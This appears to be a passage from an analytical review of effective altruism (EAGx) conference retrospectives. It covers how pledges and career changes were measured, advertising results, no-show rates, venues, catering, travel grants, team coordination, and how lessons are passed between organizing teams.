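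Amsterdam's figures for donations are much firmer. Attendees made 57 pledges through Giving What We Can, 26 to give 10% of their income and 31 for a trial period. Giving What We Can valued the pledges at about $2.9 million in expected lifetime giving, or $436,000 after allowing for what people would have given anyway. A volunteer at a booth can record a pledge on the spot, whereas a move into AI safety may take a year of study and job applications. Organizers who publish only what they can count during the weekend will therefore make their conferences look better at raising money than at changing careers, even if they aren't.

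Follow-up surveys haven't shown whether attendees went on to work on AI. Ikta and colleagues planned to find out how long connections lasted but didn't mention careers. In their six-month study in Australia, Fodor and Tidmarsh didn't ask whether anyone had started working on AI. One commenter on the study credited their first EAGx with a complete change of career, but into community building.

Organizations can track AI careers. According to Herbert's line-up, the Talos Network, which helps people into AI policy, has launched more than 100 people into governance roles across Europe. A careers programme can follow its alumni more easily than a conference can follow 500 people who came for a weekend. But conference organizers could use a method Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested, recording attendees' plans soon after the event and checking later whether they carried them out. The Cambridge team could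 have asked the 30% which cause they had in mind, then written to them a year later.

That would show how many had moved into AI safety, but not how many would have done so anyway. The second number could be large in a place like Berkeley, where local AI safety organizations were already attracting the applicants.

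## Logistics problems and the lessons passed on

Organizers have to book a venue and order food well before they know how many people will come. In Latin America in 2023, the team greatly overestimated attendance. They had a venue for 350, but only 283 people registered and 60 of those didn't come, a no-show rate of 21% when the team had expected 10%. Ikta and colleagues realized they wouldn't get enough good applications only about a week before the deadline, which was too late to advertise more widely. Their contracts also left little room to reduce the catering.

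The Santiago summit of July 2025, a one-day event that CEA also supported, had an even higher no-show rate of 34%. Sargent (2025), in *EA Summit*, reports that 87 of the 133 people registered came. The team had expected a no-show rate of 15% and had sent repeated emails with a one-click cancellation button. Sargent suspects that free registration let people sign up without much commitment, and suggests double confirmation by WhatsApp, more overbooking and perhaps a symbolic deposit.

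A deposit might not have helped in Latin America in 2023, where some people cancelled because their travel money hadn't arrived. Not every event had a high no-show rate. In Sydney in 2024, Loughhead and colleagues had 278 registrations and 259 attendees, a no-show rate of 7%.

### Did advertising fill Amsterdam?

The Amsterdam team received 906 applications in 2025, 336 more than Utrecht had received the year before. Herbert had hired two outside marketing teams, and in his post he called marketing the "highest-leverage thing we changed". In the comments, he estimated that it explained 20–50% of the increase, most likely 30–35%.

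The main campaign ran on Instagram. People who tapped an advertisement saw a form with their name and email address already filled in, and those who submitted it received two emails linking to the application page. About 50,000 people saw the advertisements, 6,000 clicked, 709 submitted the form and 612 entered the email sequence. Only 30–40 clicked through to the application page. Nobody knows how many of them applied, because the EA Global website, where people apply, doesn't support the tracking code the team needed. The team built its own landing page to get around this, but made a mistake with the tracking code there.

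If 40 people clicked through and all applied because of the advertisements, they would account for 12% of the increase. Herbert gets a higher figure by assuming that 5–15% of the 709 (35–105 people) applied by some route, and adding a few dozen applications for LinkedIn posts and campus posters. He admits he has no data for the 5–15% assumption, which most of his estimate depends on.

The feedback survey is also inconclusive. About 2% of respondents credited Instagram advertisements and 3% credited LinkedIn, but only 98 people answered the question. Herbert argues that newcomers who came through an advertisement may be less likely to fill in a survey, and that people who saw an advertisement and later heard about the conference from a friend would credit the friend. Both points are reasonable, but they could explain away almost any low figure.

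Other things also changed between the two conferences. Amsterdam is better known than Utrecht, which may have attracted applicants, but the Berlin conference and a large online CEA event were held around the same time and may have drawn some away. Herbert suggests matching the 709 email addresses against the list of applicants. This would at least show how many of those people applied, though some would probably have applied anyway.

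Other teams have had mixed results from advertising. In Mexico City in 2025, 17% of attendees had heard about the conference through its social media campaign, but attendance still fell. Ikta and colleagues concluded that they had started advertising too late and that some early ads made little sense to people unfamiliar with effective altruism. The Australasian team credits its LinkedIn outreach with seven extra attendees in 2025, at about A$160 each, but found it hard to measure the effect of the rest of its marketing. It may also have lost some applicants when the application form closed early by mistake. The team noticed in the morning, New Zealand time, but the CEA staff who handle the website were in a distant time zone and didn't fix it until late that evening.

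### Venues and dates

New York's organizers spent two and a half months looking for a venue. They found more than 150 candidates, contacted over 40, visited at least 12 and negotiated with four. They had almost signed with one when they learned that another conference, with some of the same potential speakers and attendees, would take place on the same date. They eventually chose the cheapest venue that met their needs, though some attendees thought it looked too luxurious.

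Most venues charge a fixed price for the whole space, so only the catering bill depends on attendance. This venue charged a "full meeting package" for each person, so the cost of the space also depended on attendance. Attendance was hard to predict because CEA's rules let people register until the day of the conference and get a full refund if they cancelled. About 24% of applications arrived in the last four days before the deadline, and the headcount changed by more than 5% in the last two days before the event.

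If the team underestimated attendance, the venue would still charge for the extra people but might not have enough food for them. The organizers therefore guessed high, then admitted some late applicants once they saw they were paying for empty places. In *EAGxNYC 2023* they regret this, because it encouraged people to think deadlines are optional. One commenter proposed charging late applicants perhaps $50 for each day of delay. A fee would be easier to enforce than a strict deadline, since organizers find it hard to turn away a strong candidate.

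Berkeley's organizers found only one suitable venue, and it had a single free weekend left in 2022, in early December. One of them later wished that more students had come, but it was exam season. Amsterdam also held its conference in December, and attendees complained about exams and holidays.

From talking to past organizers, the Berkeley team concluded that it was much easier to have the space, food, sound equipment and bedrooms under one contract, and it recommends this to others. But its contract required a minimum spend on catering and banned outside food, and most of the negative feedback was about food.

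Attendees' main complaint about the Amsterdam venue was noise. More people came than the team had expected, which lowered the cost per head but made the areas for one-on-ones, the most important part of the conference, too loud for a proper conversation.

### Visas, travel money and scams

The 2023 Latin American conference began on 6 January. Many of the staff who approved travel grants had been on holiday, and several applicants heard nothing until the conference was over. They had to ask their families for money or cancel the trip. Ikta and colleagues advised later teams not to hold an EAGx between 20 December and 15 January.

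The 2024 conference took place in February, but some people again missed it because their money arrived too late, this time after problems with bank transfers, so the holiday date had been only part of the cause. Visas caused trouble in all three years. In 2025 the team was considering creating a legal entity in Mexico to simplify the invitations that some visitors need.

In 2025, the Australasian team caught several scam applications from people trying to get travel support paid upfront. It warned other organizers but didn't explain publicly how it had spotted the scams, presumably to avoid helping future scammers.

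Solving both problems at once is hard. People who can't afford the journey need the money before they travel, but paying in advance also attracts scammers. Checking applications more carefully takes time, and some genuine attendees in Latin America had already missed the conference because of delays. Paying only after the event would stop most scams but exclude many of the people the grants are meant for.

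### Work that nobody owned

Berkeley's three core organizers had a difficult couple of months in the autumn of 2022, which they attributed to different working styles and expectations. One of them, Elika Somani, had written most of the strategy documents and kept taking on unassigned jobs, such as writing a speaker handbook. Somani ended up doing much more than the others and wrote in *EAGxBerkeley 2022* that the conference had become too much "Elika's vision". The team had invited comments on the documents, but being able to comment on a plan doesn't necessarily make people feel that it is theirs. Somani recommends writing the strategy together in a meeting and agreeing how to divide unexpected tasks.

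New York had similar problems the following summer. Its four core organizers came together about five months before the conference, and some had never met each other. One left about halfway through, and others had health problems or changes in their jobs. Some organizers preferred their own software to the team's shared tools, which led to missed deadlines. The local group, EA NYC, was supposed to have a say in important decisions, but nobody defined exactly what that meant. As a result, some tasks got too little help while others were done twice.

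The long version of *EAGxNYC 2023* recommends making clear who owns each task and having more than one person keep track of the important ones. That way, someone can step in if the owner falls ill or leaves. The New York and Berkeley teams had both lost people, including Berkeley's first volunteer coordinator.

### Lessons used, overcorrected and repeated

The clearest improvement was in the food at the Mexico City conference. Attendees rated it below 5 out of 10 in 2024, when the caterer mistakenly quoted too low a price and changed chefs after a successful tasting. In 2025 the organizers kept the same caterer but worked closely with it on a vegan menu, and bought the coffee-break snacks themselves. The rating rose to 7.5.

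Higher spending probably helped too. The team spent $17,256 on catering for 253 people in 2024 and $19,794 on food and coffee breaks for 182 people in 2025. If the two figures cover the same things, spending per head rose by about 60%, from $68 to $109. The team says the new coffee breaks cost no more than the old ones, so most of the increase probably went on meals. A later team that planned as carefully but without the extra money might not get the same result.

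Nuts had caused problems at two of the previous three conferences in Australasia, so the 2025 team removed them from the menu. This was a sensible fix because avoiding nuts no longer depended on every dish being labelled correctly. The team also emailed everybody with a dietary restriction beforehand to explain what would be served. The food score rose from 7.31 to 8.41, though the team thinks it was lucky to have a competent and responsive caterer.

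T-shirt sizes have been surprisingly difficult to get right. Berkeley quickly ran out of size Large. New York ran out of the smaller sizes after trying to correct for earlier conferences. Its explanation is confusing, because the team says it was responding to reports of too many large shirts, which should have led it to order more small ones. Australasia's shirts were too small on average in 2024 and too large in 2025.

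Leftover shirts don't reliably show which sizes people wanted, because people take another size when theirs runs out. New York's organizers recommended asking for sizes on the application form, and the question was added to the standard form for EA Global. The Australasian team doesn't say whether its form included the question.

The New York organizers also drew the wrong lesson from Berkeley. They had understood that Berkeley's conference stayed busy in the evening without dinner, so they kept their venue open on Saturday and Sunday evenings even though they couldn't afford to serve dinner. They were surprised to find it almost empty after 8pm, and in the last hour there were as many staff as attendees. They thought the savings in overtime fees alone would have justified closing early. They guessed afterwards that Berkeley had stayed busy because many people there were staying in the conference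 hotel.

But Berkeley's meal schedule, which lists dinner on both Friday and Saturday, would have shown that the comparison was wrong. The hotel may also have mattered. Berkeley's organizers had to fill at least 75 rooms and hoped to put three or four people in each, which would have housed 225–300 of their 550–600 attendees, but they don't say how many people stayed there. The question about dinners is still relevant because CEA (2024) cut Saturday and Sunday dinners from its own EA Global conferences to save money.

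The Santiago organizers had read about catering problems in a Latin American retrospective. They talked to the chef repeatedly and spent more than a third of their budget on food. The chef still confused vegan with vegetarian and put non-vegan ingredients in the menu, so the team had to delay lunch to fix the problem.

Reading about the problem had made the team careful but hadn't given them a way to catch the mistake. Sargent now recommends getting the ingredients approved in writing and making one person responsible for checking everything served. These instructions are more useful to the next team than another warning about caterers, because the team can tell whether it has followed them.

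### Why every team says "start earlier"

Latin America's 2023 organizers held their first team meeting six weeks before the conference and wished they had started earlier. In 2024, the Australasian team recommended booking the venue sooner, and a year later the team reported that opening applications and launching the event app had both taken longer than expected. New York's organizers had read advice to start early and tried to follow it, but they still advised others to start even earlier. The EA Forum's *Event strategy* page lists a post with "start early" in its title, co-written by Vaidehi Agarwalla, who had helped the Berkeley team with its strategy.

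One reason is that local teams don't control their whole timetable, however well organized they are. New York didn't have a definite budget until less than four months before the conference. Berkeley opened applications later than it wanted because CEA was changing the admissions process, and Australasia's delays were partly due to CEA staff being ill, away or in another time zone.

Applicants also wait until the deadline to apply, and organizers have reasons to set it late. Many good candidates don't know whether they are free until shortly before the event, and an early deadline might exclude them. CEA has tried earlier deadlines but then extended them to fill the conferences. Late deadlines also cause problems. The New York organizers put some early applicants on a waiting list before they knew how many others would apply. By the time the organizers offered them places, some may no longer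 have been able to come.

Starting earlier is also easy advice to give after any conference, since another month would have made almost every problem smaller. The extra month may not always be worth having, and none of the teams measured what it would have gained.

Berkeley's experience suggests that a smooth conference depends on more than when planning starts. Its team formed in June for a conference in early December, which gave it only slightly more time than New York had. But it found its venue by the end of July and tried to finish each job earlier than CEA's handbook suggested. The team thought this worked because somebody took charge of the timetable and enforced it. Although the team missed a number of name tags, one organizer wrote that being at the conference was "pleasantly boring".

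### How lessons travel

Public retrospectives reach the most people, including teams in other countries that have never met the authors. But they are long, and readers can miss corrections or the details that made something work. For example, someone who reads Herbert's post but not the comments will come away more confident about advertising than Herbert is.

CEA's handbook gives teams a standard timetable and a modest minimum for success, which Ikta and colleagues quote as "getting lots of EAs in a large room and feeding them intermittently". One of Berkeley's organizers wished he had studied the handbook more closely earlier on.

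Interviews are better for learning things that nobody thought to write down. Mat Allen, another of Berkeley's organizers, spoke to three or four past organizers in a week. None explicitly told him to find a venue that handled everything, but he noticed how relieved the organizers who had one sounded. He recommends asking for help again midway through and in the final month, because new questions come up along the way. The EAGxBerkeley team points out that it can take three to five months to find out whether a decision was right. Most teams run only one conference, so by then they have no chance to use what they learned.

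Experienced people can also do the job again. Amsterdam's production officer and the man who handled admissions and volunteers had both worked on the Utrecht conference, and Herbert says their experience made a huge difference. Arthur Malone, the New York lead who now works for CEA, may also have passed on his experience to the Santiago team, since Sargent thanks an "Arthur" for guidance.

Changes to standard forms require the least effort from later teams. The suggestion to ask for T-shirt sizes began in a shared Slack channel, and once the question is on the form, later teams don't need to remember why it was added. The Australasia organizers moved sign-ups for their buddy programme, which pairs attendees before the conference, from a separate form to the registration form. About a tenth of attendees had signed up in 2024, and a third of registrants did in 2025, though many of the pairs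 never met.

### Australia's permanent host

Australian conferences used to pass from one temporary committee to another. EA Australia, a national organization, took over in 2024, and the hours reported in *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective* fell sharply:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers | 23 | 4 | 6 |
| Hours worked | 2,440 | 1,450 | 1,580 |
| Attendees | 279 | 259 | 242 |
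| Hours per attendee | 8.7 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

The total fell by 41% in the first year under the new host, but much of that drop may have come from having a smaller team. Twenty-three people need a lot of meetings and messages to stay coordinated, and a temporary committee could also have chosen to have only four organizers. The 2024 figure covers only the core team, so if the 2023 figure includes people with smaller roles, part of the difference comes from who was counted.

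The conferences also changed. The 2023 one was held at the University of Melbourne, the 2024 one at several venues in Sydney, and the 2025 one at a commercial conference venue. Attendance fell each year. The 2024 team could draw on *Report and data for EAGxAustralia 2023* and the full report behind it, which the previous organizers had written partly for later teams. The hours rose by 9% in 2025, when a permanent host might have been expected to save more time. This doesn't show that the host had stopped helping, because the team had added two people and was trying new things, including a regular review of its goals.

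Some of the practical details are better evidence for the host. EA Australia can claim back sales tax, which saves about 10% on most expenses. It can also own equipment without worrying that the next committee will lose it. In 2024 the team borrowed laptops for slides, which went badly, so in 2025 it bought three for about the price of hiring them for a weekend. The team also bought a badge printer in 2024, so it can print badges for late requests on site, which would have been useful in Berkeley.

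The team also changed its programme based on its 2024 retrospective. Few people had come to the Friday keynote that year, and the team thought the organization fair, where attendees meet groups working on different problems, deserved more investment. In 2025 it replaced the keynote with the fair and was pleased with the result.

But Bridget Loughhead and Tom Hutton led both conferences run under EA Australia, so it is hard to separate the organization's institutional memory from their own contributions. A conference run by new leaders with the same files, equipment and routines would be a better test.
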